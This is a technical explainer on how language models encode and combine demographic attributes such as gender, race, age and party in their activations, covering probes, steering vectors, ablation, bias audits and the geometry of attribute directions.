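# How language models represent and combine demographic attributes in their activations

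## Activations, directions and what it means for attributes to combine

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Those probabilities change if the text begins by describing a person as Black, Republican and 60 years old. The model calculates them in stages, and at every stage it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. Race, party and age are attributes, meaning demographic properties with two or more values. A persona that combines two or more attributes is an intersectional persona. Researchers want to know how one activation represents several attributes at once, and how much each attribute affects the model's answer.

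How models combine demographic attributes matters in practice to survey researchers, who have begun to use models as synthetic respondents for groups that polls barely reach. A single wave of a major American panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026). It also matters to users of chat assistants. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) documents that an assistant's recommendations can shift in response to several cues at once. A cue is wording that suggests an attribute without stating it.

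### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, for sociologists. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. It then replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers can define an arrow on a sheet of paper, these 4,096 numbers define an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper.

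The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector at the end of a question can come to carry something from the word "Republican" two paragraphs earlier. It also has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

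h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The final state of the stream is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes it. Attributes need not add in the same way, because each layer applies nonlinear functions to the whole running total. The output for a Black Republican may be something that no layer would produce for either attribute alone. Whether attributes add is an empirical question.

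To produce a word, the model takes the final vector at the last position, rescales it, and computes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. (A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" have scores high enough to matter. If their scores are equal, "Yes" has a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit raises that by 23 points to 73%, and a second unit adds only 15 more, bringing it to 88%. The later layers and this output step form the readout, the part of the model that turns an activation into an answer.

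### A property as a direction

The idea that makes the question of addition precise is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised, each property of the input (they say "feature") has its own direction in activation space. A text that has one property with strength x₁ and another with strength x₂ produces the activation

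x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. How the model gets from the words to the strengths can be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be a plain sum. The standard illustration is older than transformers: in some word embeddings, which assign a single fixed vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

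Even this example is less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every property is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since researchers have found models that place the days of the week around a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. Counterexamples cannot refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the property in question is not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in it, one property and one set of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes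 that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

Whether researchers find a property in a model's activations can depend on how they define it. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, identified a piece's colour with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent with 99% accuracy. Gender and age can pose the same problem. The difference between "king" and "queen" may not be the same property as the gender that a model associates with the word "nurse", and a straight line from a 20-year-old persona to a 60-year-old one may not pass through the 40-year-old one. Race has several values, so it will generally need several directions, one for each contrast.

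### More properties than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and text varies in far more ways than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition to represent more properties than they have dimensions. In superposition, the directions are only almost perpendicular, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one experiment, they gave a very small network two dimensions to represent five properties. When the properties were common, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

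This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives them a dot product of 0.31, so an input with only one property at full strength also produces a reading of about a third of full strength for each neighbouring property. If properties are rare, a later step can discard such faint readings. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to large models.

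*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one property is present, and the network has to avoid registering the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to distinguish this from one property at greater strength. For example, when two neighbours in the pentagon are both active, each reads 1.31. An intersectional persona always involves simultaneous interference. Toy networks seem to avoid overlap between properties that often occur together and allow it between properties that rarely do. If language models behaved the same way, the directions for "Democrat" and "Republican" could overlap with little harm, while two attributes that often appear in the same sentence would get directions that overlap less. This is a guess based on toy networks, but it can be tested.

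Overlap between two directions does not by itself mean that the model confuses the two attributes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction along which a property enters the activation, a, from the direction along which a linear probe reads it, b. If attributes A and B are present with strengths z_A and z_B, the probe for A returns

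z_A (b_A · a_A) + z_B (b_A · a_B)

The second term is the interference. It raises the reading of A when positive and lowers it when negative. It is zero whenever the probe for A is perpendicular to the direction of B, even if the directions of A and B are close together. So a small angle between the directions for race and party, for example, is weak evidence that a readout of one must be affected by the other.

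Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions a model needs to represent m properties when at most k are present in any one text. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover all the properties, and nearly that many are necessary. With non-linear probes, on the order of k log(m/k) would be enough. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows much faster with k than with m. Each attribute in a persona adds one to k, but k also counts everything else the text expresses, and two or three attributes are a small part of that total.

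### Adding one vector, then two

If a property is a direction, a researcher can change the model's behaviour by pushing the activation along it. The operation is

h′ = h + a·v

where h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector and a is a number that sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, obtained v by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one activation from the other. In a test on GPT-2-XL, an early model with 48 layers, they used a vector for weddings and the neutral opening "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer more than 90% of the continuations contained a word connected with weddings, against about 2% without the vector. Strengths between 3 and 15 were typical. Much larger ones, as Ma notes, can reduce the output to nonsense.

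For a demographic attribute, v is usually a difference between average activations for two values, such as male and female personas, though there are several ways to estimate it and they do not always agree. With two attributes there are three vectors to compare. Write v_A for the change in the activation that attribute A causes relative to a neutral text, v_B for the change that B causes, and v_AB for the change when the text contains both. The additive claim is

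v_AB = v_A + v_B

Yan and colleagues test whether attributes combine by addition by finding the weights α and β that bring αv_A + βv_B as close as possible to v_AB. Addition is exact if both weights equal 1 and there is no remainder. Weights near 1 with a large remainder would mean that the model represents the combination partly through something that neither attribute produces alone.

### Four ways for two attributes to combine

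The same vocabulary applies to answers, where the numbers are easier to follow. Suppose that 50% of a population answers yes to some question, and that 60% of group A and 45% of group B do. Relative to the population, membership of A goes with a shift of +10 points and membership of B with a shift of −5. People who belong to both groups might then answer in any of these ways:

| Pattern | Weight on A's shift | Weight on B's shift | Share answering yes |
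|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 1 | 50 + 10 − 5 = 55% |
| Dominance by A | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Dominance by B | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| Averaging | ½ | ½ | 52.5% |

An interaction is the difference between the actual value and the value that addition predicts. If 70% of the people in both groups say yes and addition predicts 55%, the interaction is 15 points. It can also be calculated as a difference of differences. Moving from the population to A raises the share by 10 points, while moving from B to the people in both groups raises it by 25, and 25 − 10 = 15. Yan and colleagues use a contrast of this form to test whether the effect of a racial cue depends on the gender cue beside it.

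A joint effect is sub-additive when it is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Dominance (sometimes called collapse) is often sub-additive, but it isn't here because the two attributes shift the answer in opposite directions. Dominance by A gives a 10-point shift, twice the 5-point shift under addition. If 55% of group B had said yes, addition would predict 65%, and dominance by A would be sub-additive because it would still predict 60%. One question is not enough to tell which pattern holds, since an observed 60% fits both dominance by A and addition with a 5-point interaction.

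Researchers therefore estimate the weights over many questions and many groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos do this with the full distribution of answers to each question. On one question from the Pew Research Center's American panel, 34% of the population worried a lot about paying bills, compared with 12% of those earning $100,000 or more. The shift for high earners consists of this −22-point difference and the differences for the other answers. They call such a shift a "steering vector", although it is a difference between two sets of survey percentages and is not added to a model's activations. From these estimates, they conclude that prompted personas mostly keep one attribute and lose the other.

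### Where the addition takes place

The question of whether attributes add can mean three things. A yes to one does not imply a yes to another, although results about one are often quoted as if they answered the others. The first is whether the representations add, which a researcher tests by comparing the activations that different texts produce, without changing anything inside the model. The second is whether injected vectors add in their effects. Here the researcher adds a·v_A and a·v_B to the activation, so the sum at that point holds by construction, and the test is whether the change in behaviour equals the total of the changes that each vector causes alone. The third is whether the outputs add, which a researcher can test using only prompts and answers.

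The effects of two attributes can add in a model's activations and scores but not in its output probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. For example, if "Yes" and "No" start with equal scores and each attribute raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by one unit, the probability of "Yes" rises from 50% to 73% with one attribute and to 88% with both. Adding the two percentage-point increases would predict 96%. Conversely, a large interaction in the activations may not change the answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer is a single number, while the activation behind it has thousands, so the interaction can lie along directions that the readout ignores.

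The readout may also make little use of an attribute that the activations plainly contain. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe is evidence only that a model forms a representation, not that it uses it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found an example in Mistral-7B. At certain places inside the model, the distances between demographic groups resembled the distances between those groups' real survey answers. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

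Injected vectors bring a complication of their own, which follows from a formula that Ma uses. If f is the function from the final activation to a decision, then for a small push

f(h + a·v) ≈ f(h) + a (∇f · v)

where ∇f lists how sensitive the decision is to each number in the activation. Put v_A + v_B in place of v and the right-hand side splits into one term for each attribute. Any smooth readout will therefore look additive if the researcher pushes gently enough, whether or not the model adds the two attributes when it reads about them in a prompt. At the strengths that visibly change behaviour the approximation may fail, and the push may also carry the activation to a point that no ordinary text would reach. Additive steering at low strength is thus poor evidence about how the model represents a Black Republican, and a failure to add at high strength is not much better.

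## How a demographic attribute is located in activations

To test whether v_AB equals v_A + v_B, researchers first need v_A. Models don't have labelled directions for attributes such as age or race, so they must estimate one from examples. They collect texts that differ in the attribute, record the model's activations on them, and find a direction that separates the two groups, usually by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's or by training a classifier. Both methods find a direction for whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts, which may not be the intended attribute.

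### Subtracting averages

According to Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, the most widely used method is the difference of means. It needs two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the attribute and ideally in nothing else, such as sentences about women and sentences about men. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the activation at one token. This is usually the last one, since attention can bring information there from every earlier token. The direction at layer ℓ is the average activation for A minus the average for B:

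u_ℓ = (1/n_A) Σ_(x in A) h_ℓ(x) − (1/n_B) Σ_(x in B) h_ℓ(x)

where h_ℓ(x) is the activation for prompt x, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of prompts. A model with 32 layers gives 32 candidates. Researchers often try each of them as a steering vector and keep the one that works best.

Averaging cancels random variation within each set, but not systematic differences between the sets. If the sentences about women mention nurses more often, the vector will point partly towards nursing.

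Cyberey and colleagues tried to filter out such unrelated signals by letting the model sort the prompts. They gave eight models sentences with gender-stereotyped adjectives, replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones in half of them, and asked for the person's gender. Each prompt x then had a score

s_x = P_x(female) − P_x(male)

Prompts that scored above 0.05 formed one set, prompts below −0.05 formed another, and the rest served as a neutral reference. The researchers subtracted the average neutral activation from every other activation, averaged each set using the scores as weights, scaled both averages to length one and took the difference. In six of the eight models, an activation's position along this weighted vector correlated more strongly with the model's answers on new sentences than its position along the plain difference of means. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.98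 for the weighted vector and 0.84 for the plain difference. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted vector, because it is built using the same kind of score that it is tested on predicting.

### Training a probe

A linear probe needs activations with labels. It assigns a weight to each number in the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ · h), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

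Here h is the activation, θ is the list of weights, and p is the estimated probability that the text belongs to the group. Training adjusts θ until p is close to 1 for texts that belong to the group and close to 0 for other texts, usually with a penalty on large weights. An attribute with four values needs four probes, each separating one value from the rest. The researcher then measures accuracy on texts not used in training. θ has as many numbers as the activation, so it is also a direction in activation space that researchers can use as a steering vector.

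The difference of means and a linear probe can give different directions on the same data. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. On average, the first is higher by 1 for texts about women than for texts about men, and the second is the same for both. Both numbers also vary by equal amounts for other reasons, and this variation has a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear probe has weights in the proportion (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second number removes some of the noise it shares with the first. The two directions are 39 degrees apart. A researcher who steers by adding the probe's weights will therefore also lower the second number, even though its average is the same for texts about women and men.

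Results also depend on where in the model the researcher looks, and no single layer is best for everything. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probes for gendered writing style peaked at layer 5 of a 28-layer Llama model. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1-8B, Cyberey and colleagues got their best vectors for the gender a model names when asked from layers 25 and 26. The residual stream may not be the best place to look, because it sums the outputs of every component and can dilute what a few of them contribute. Researchers can instead examine individual attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within each layer. Robbani measured the distances inside Mistral-7B between groups defined by religion and party, and compared them with the distances between the groups' survey answers. The correlation was 0.26 at the best point in the residual stream and 0.60 at the best single head. Picking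 the best of 1,024 heads inflates the 0.60 figure, and the corrected estimates range from 0.44 to 0.52.

### The user in Llama-2-Chat

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early application of probes to demographics. It investigated whether Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta, forms a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to. The researchers had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 synthetic ones. The prompt for a male user, for instance, asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". To check the labels, they had GPT-4 classify the users' attributes, and its answers matched the labels in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

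To read an attribute, Chen and colleagues appended "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) to the conversation and trained probes on the residual stream at the last token. At the best layers, these "reading probes" had an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

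They also trained "control probes" on activations at the end of the user's last message, without the extra sentence. During generation, they added the weights of a control probe to the activation in ten neighbouring layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, one steered towards each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the groups for every question about age and education, 97% of those about socioeconomic status and 93% of those about gender. Steering also changed the factual information the chatbot gave. The unsteered chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed that no direct flights existed.

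### What the wording already gives away

In October 2026 Pranjal Garg, who is not the Garg of the work with Kleinberg and Peng on counting features, returned to these conversations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's accuracy has no meaning until one knows how well the attribute can be predicted without the model. Garg therefore trained a classifier on the text alone. Its inputs were counts of single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur everywhere. It had no access to a language model, and it still came close to the published probes:

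| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone, across generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the wording classifier's, and every control probe's accuracy is below the classifier's estimated accuracy. The classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the invented user writes. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy after training on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing on Llama-2-Chat's. The drop suggests that it partly learned how a particular model portrays a woman or a pensioner.

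These results do not refute the user model. A probe would likely score in the nineties whether Llama-2-Chat infers the user's gender and represents it as a direction or only passes the telltale words on to later positions, because those words are enough to predict gender. High probe accuracy therefore cannot help decide between the two explanations. The wording classifier already scores 0.92, so a gender probe could improve on it by at most 8 points. Garg points out that settling the matter would take conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away.

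The rise in accuracy with depth is weaker evidence than it seems. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the last position layer by layer, so even a model that only moved information about words between positions could show such a rise. The steering results are a different kind of evidence, and Garg's comparison does not affect them.

Some well-known probes pass the same test easily. Earlier researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons between numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes, which use a direction in the activations, scored 0.97 on the translations. Garg's wording classifier, which uses word counts, scored 0.49 after the same transfer, no better than chance.

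### Training on statements, testing on hints

The same strategy works for demographics if the probe is trained on one type of text and tested on another. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had already objected that Chen and colleagues' invented users mostly reveal themselves through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate a stereotype's effect. They trained probes only on short introductions. The user stated an attribute outright in some ("I am a 16-year-old") and none in others, so the probes had a "no information" option. The probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B. This accuracy is unimpressive in itself, since the introductions name the group and a list of words could identify it equally well.

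The researchers then ran six rounds of conversation in which the user never stated a demographic attribute but mentioned things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup or beer. A word counter trained on the introductions could do little with miso soup, so any link between it and "Asian" has to come from the model. In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral content. In Llama, the shares were 24.6% and zero. When users asked outright what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The stereotype sometimes appeared in responses to indirect requests. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

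Stereotypes could even affect the result after the user had stated their gender. When users then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender, Llama's probe was wrong up to 38.6% of the time. The probes also made errors that stereotypes don't explain, as when those for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child in neutral conversations. Even a probe that is perfect on text like its training data can therefore become unreliable within a few turns of conversation.

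Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar design with names and occupations. They trained probes on explicit statements in four models, with between 1 and 24 billion parameters, and the same probes predicted demographics from the indirect cues. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probes' best AUC was 0.995 and that results were strongest in the middle layers. (The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member.) This transfer is better evidence for a direction than Chen and colleagues' accuracies, because the training and test texts differ. But it doesn't show whether the direction represents the user's gender or an association between, say, nursing and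 women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the attributes that the models infer as stereotypical.

### When real people write the conversations

Unlike invented users, real users seldom make their attributes conspicuous. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and 26,521 from a second dataset with participants in India and the United States. Participants in both datasets had reported their own demographics. The researchers trained probes at the last token in Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared them with random guessing and always choosing the largest group.

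The probes slightly beat both baselines in some of the later layers, except for Gemma's probe for education on PRISM. The measure was macro F1, which combines the share of a probe's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds, then averages over groups. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size, where random guessing gives 50. The probes did best on English proficiency, which is visible in the writing. Asking a model directly was no better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, beat the largest-group baseline for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

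The models respond to the topic of a conversation more than to the user's demographic group. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions to the end of the conversations, including one about what salary to ask for in a new job. When two users had discussed the same topic, the salaries Gemma recommended to them differed by an average of $1,483 if they were in the same demographic group and $1,508 if they were in different groups. When they had discussed different topics, the averages were $1,677 and $1,681. Changing the topic therefore increased the average difference by more than $170, while changing the group increased it by at most $25.

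However, topic and demographics are correlated. Younger users more often discuss looking for a job, and models recommend lower salaries after such conversations, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations even if the model has not inferred their age. Adding topic to the statistical models reduced the influence of the demographic variables by about 15%, so topic accounts for some of their effect but leaves much of it unexplained.

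The difference of means between activations from real conversations by younger and older people will therefore point partly towards job hunting. Controlling the topic would help, but it would also remove one of the ways age shows in what people write. Many participants in the second dataset had to start from one of 560 prepared questions, which may be one reason the probes found so little there.

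### Why reading is not enough

Even a probe that passes all these checks does not show that the readout uses the attribute. A small push along a direction perpendicular to ∇f has almost no effect on the answer, however well a probe reads the attribute from that direction. Chen and colleagues' reading probes identified gender more accurately than their control probes (0.94 against 0.91) but steered the model less reliably, succeeding on 80% of the questions instead of 93%.

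Adding a vector tests whether the model responds to a direction. To test whether it depends on the direction, a researcher can use ablation, which removes the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. Cyberey and colleagues applied this to their weighted gender vectors and measured the typical gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male" when the model names a person's gender. In Mistral-Nemo-12B the gap fell from 0.65 to 0.02, so one direction accounted for nearly all of it. In Llama 3.1-8B it fell from 0.65 to 0.32. Half of the gap survived, which means that the model could still get gender from somewhere else. With the plain difference of means in Llama, it fell only to 0.60. Had the researchers stopped there, they might have concluded that Llama barely uses a gender direction, when the fault lay with the vector.

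Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found a different limit when they steered with their probes. A probe can recognise that an attribute is absent without supplying a direction that produces that absence. When they steered towards the gender or race that the user had stated, that group was the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotypes. But when they steered towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

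### Gender and race in an audit

The most thorough causal test of single attributes is a 2026 audit of models in simulated decisions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, had models assess loan applicants, convict or acquit defendants, admit students and answer medical questions. They took explicit mentions of gender and race out of the prompts, or made them neutral, and varied the attribute inside the model:

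h′ = h − ρ v̂ + λ v, with ρ = (h − h̄₀) · v̂

where h̄₀ is the average activation for neutral texts. The term ρ v̂ removes whatever the text already expresses along the direction, so that every case starts from the same neutral point. The strength λ then runs from −1 (male, or white) to 1 (female, or Black) in steps of 0.2. The slope of the model's output against λ is its sensitivity to the attribute. A model that judges loans without regard to gender should have a slope near zero.

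For gender, the audit is fairly convincing. In Llama 3.1-8B, steering towards "female" lowered the predicted probability of bad credit, with a slope of −5.1 points, and a vector from an unrelated dataset gave a slope of −4.8. Writing "female" or "male" in the applicant's profile gave a difference of only −0.7, which an ordinary audit would have reported as almost no bias. But when Cyberey and colleagues instead gave applicants first names used almost exclusively by women or by men, the difference was −4.3. The slopes and differences are on different scales, since the steering strength λ has no natural unit, but they have the same sign. The result with names also confirms that the model reacts to gender even when the profile doesn't state it.

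The researchers also used the names to check what the vector means. Activations for more feminine names lay further along it, and their position had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.82 with the share of girls among American babies given that name. Steering had little effect on the rest of the decision. It changed the share of the variation in the output that came from credit history, employment and similar factors by at most 0.01, whereas inserting names changed it by as much as 0.07.

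Gender and race had little effect in the admissions and medical tasks for most models, so the method does not always find bias. Cyberey and colleagues never steered both attributes at once, so their results do not show how the two combine.

### Race or dialect

The race vector is harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues built it from pairs of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, many of them tweets with human translations. The two texts in each pair share their content, which controls for topic, but differ in dialect. The vector might therefore represent the writer's race, the dialect, or something that comes with the dialect, such as informality.

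*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared dialect with other cues to race and found that African American English lowered the reading level of the prompt. Reading level helped predict the model's response in all nine combinations of model and task, while the race that the model inferred helped predict it in seven.

Cyberey and colleagues made a second race vector from texts by people who each wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race. They used both vectors in the judicial task, where the only evidence is something the defendant has said. Positive numbers in the table show how many percentage points higher the conviction rate is for the Black side of the contrast.

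| Model | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector | Cosine between the vectors | Dialect of the defendant's words | Race stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +3.21 | +2.69 | 0.84 | −1.41 | −14.44 |
| Ministral-8B | +6.61 | +6.39 | 0.68 | −0.29 | −7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.25 | +1.75 | 0.70 | −1.88 | −6.35 |
| Saul-7B | +19.66 | +4.62 | 0.58 | +2.91 | −14.70 |

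The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 0 at right angles to 1 for the same direction. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0, so values from 0.58 to 0.84 mean that the two race vectors point in substantially similar directions. In three models they also have similar effects. These similarities suggest that the first vector doesn't represent only dialect, but they don't rule that out, because people who write as someone of another race may well imitate a dialect. In Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, the dialect vector has four times the effect of the identity vector. Cyberey and colleagues explain this difference by the vectors' different layers and scales.

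The last column fits least well with reading the vector as simply "race". All four models convict less often when the prompt states that the defendant is Black than when it states that the defendant is white. Steering with the vector has the opposite effect, so the vector cannot represent the same thing as the stated label. One possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid open racial bias, which would change the response to the word "Black" but leave subtler associations in place. It is safer to call the vector a direction for the racial associations of a way of writing. Later methods try to separate race from these associations more clearly by randomising the other properties of the texts or removing one direction from another.

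Other studies confirm that the choice of contrast changes what a vector means. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained one set of race probes on explicit labels and another on patients' languages and countries. In the second set, the probe for "White" pointed strongly towards words such as "Russia", because Russian was the most frequent language among the white patients in the data. *It's How You Ask* trained two probes for gender on the same messages. One identified whether the style was typical of women or men with 0.988 accuracy, and the other identified the gender of the name in the sign-off with 0.717 accuracy.

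The audit's own vectors also differ in whose attribute they represent. The gender vector comes from descriptions of a third person, and the race vector from texts in the first person. Adding them would combine the gender of someone the text describes with the race of its writer, so the sum would not represent an intersectional persona.

### What a direction for one attribute has to pass

To be convincing, a direction for a single attribute should first beat a wording baseline, which is a classifier trained only on the text, with the same labels and the same train-test split. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* makes this comparison for probes that detect whether a prompt presents demographic information as relevant to a decision or as incidental. On prompts from a different text generator, the probes reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.82 for word counts. The baseline is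 of little use when the text states the attribute, as persona prompts do, because a word like "Republican" already identifies the persona perfectly and no probe can do better.

For such prompts, the evidence has to come from transfer. A direction learned from explicit statements should also separate names, hobbies or paraphrases that were absent from its training data, without retraining, and it should do so better than a wording classifier on the same transfer test.

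Finally, changing the activation along the direction should change the model's behaviour as the attribute itself does. Adding the vector should have a graded effect, removing it should weaken the attribute's effect in ordinary text, and a random vector of the same length should do neither. Unrelated parts of the answer should not change. The gender vectors in the credit task come closest to this standard, since they agree across two source datasets and with first names. The race vectors also transfer between datasets, but their effect is opposite in sign to that of stated race.

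## Whether the directions for different attributes are separable

The directions for two attributes, such as gender and age, can be separable in three senses. They are geometrically separable if they are nearly at right angles. They are separable under steering if moving the model's activations along one direction changes how the model responds to that attribute but not to the other. They are separable under ablation if removing one direction eliminates that attribute's effect and leaves the other's intact.

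*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats two directions being orthogonal (at right angles) as equivalent to being able to change one property without changing the other. It calls directions that are not orthogonal "entangled". In some word embeddings, for example, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", because the gender direction is partly aligned with the profession direction.

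However, the equivalence fails when an attribute's entry and reading directions, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish, are different. Suppose that activations have two numbers, and that gender enters along (1, 0) and age along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. If later layers also read age along (0.6, 0.8), adding the gender vector raises the age reading by 0.6. If they read age along (0, 1), adding the gender vector doesn't change the age reading, although the angle between the entry directions is the same.

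Ablation can also fail because the model represents the attribute along other directions, as Llama 3.1-8B seems to do with gender. Yan and colleagues tried to remove the direction for one of two cues in 18 settings. Content associated with that cue fell significantly in 7 of them, and content associated with the other cue stayed the same in only 3 of those 7.

### Why one direction tilts towards another

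Unbalanced texts can tilt a gender direction towards age, just as they can towards nursing. If 70% of the female personas are young and 50% of the male ones are, the difference between the female and male means will include 0.2 times the vector from old to young. Drawing each persona's age and gender independently removes this error.

Balancing the experiment doesn't remove associations that the model learned in training. Ma gives the example of a model that conflates "female" with "younger" because the two often occur together in its training data. Such a model might shift its activation towards "young" whenever it reads "female". This learned association would then tilt the gender vector even in a perfectly balanced experiment.

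Both kinds of correlation can affect probes. For example, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a probe for French could learn to use signs of a male subject if French text were disproportionately about men.

In the toy networks, by contrast, properties that often occur together tend to have directions that don't overlap. A language model could have both tendencies, so theory alone does not predict whether, for example, the directions for race and party will overlap.

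### Subtracting the shared part

If two vectors overlap, a researcher can remove from one the part that lies along the other. This is called orthogonalisation. For gender and age, the formula is

v_(G|A) = v_G − (v_G · v_A / ‖v_A‖²) v_A

where ‖v_A‖² is the squared length of the age vector. Let v_G = (4, 2) and v_A = (1, 3). Their dot product is 4×1 + 2×3 = 10, and the squared length of v_A is 1 + 9 = 10. The fraction is therefore 1, and subtracting v_A once gives (3, −1). This is perpendicular to v_A, because 3×1 − 1×3 = 0. The gender vector's length has fallen from 4.5 to 3.2.

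Applied to age instead, the same formula removes the gender part from v_A and leaves (−1, 2). The two corrected vectors have a cosine of −0.71, so they are not perpendicular. The original vectors had a cosine of +0.71, so correcting each for the other has reversed the sign of the overlap. To get a perpendicular pair, the researcher has to correct only one vector, which assigns the whole shared part to the uncorrected attribute. The choice of which vector to correct also matters to anyone who orthogonalises vectors before adding them, since it changes the sum.

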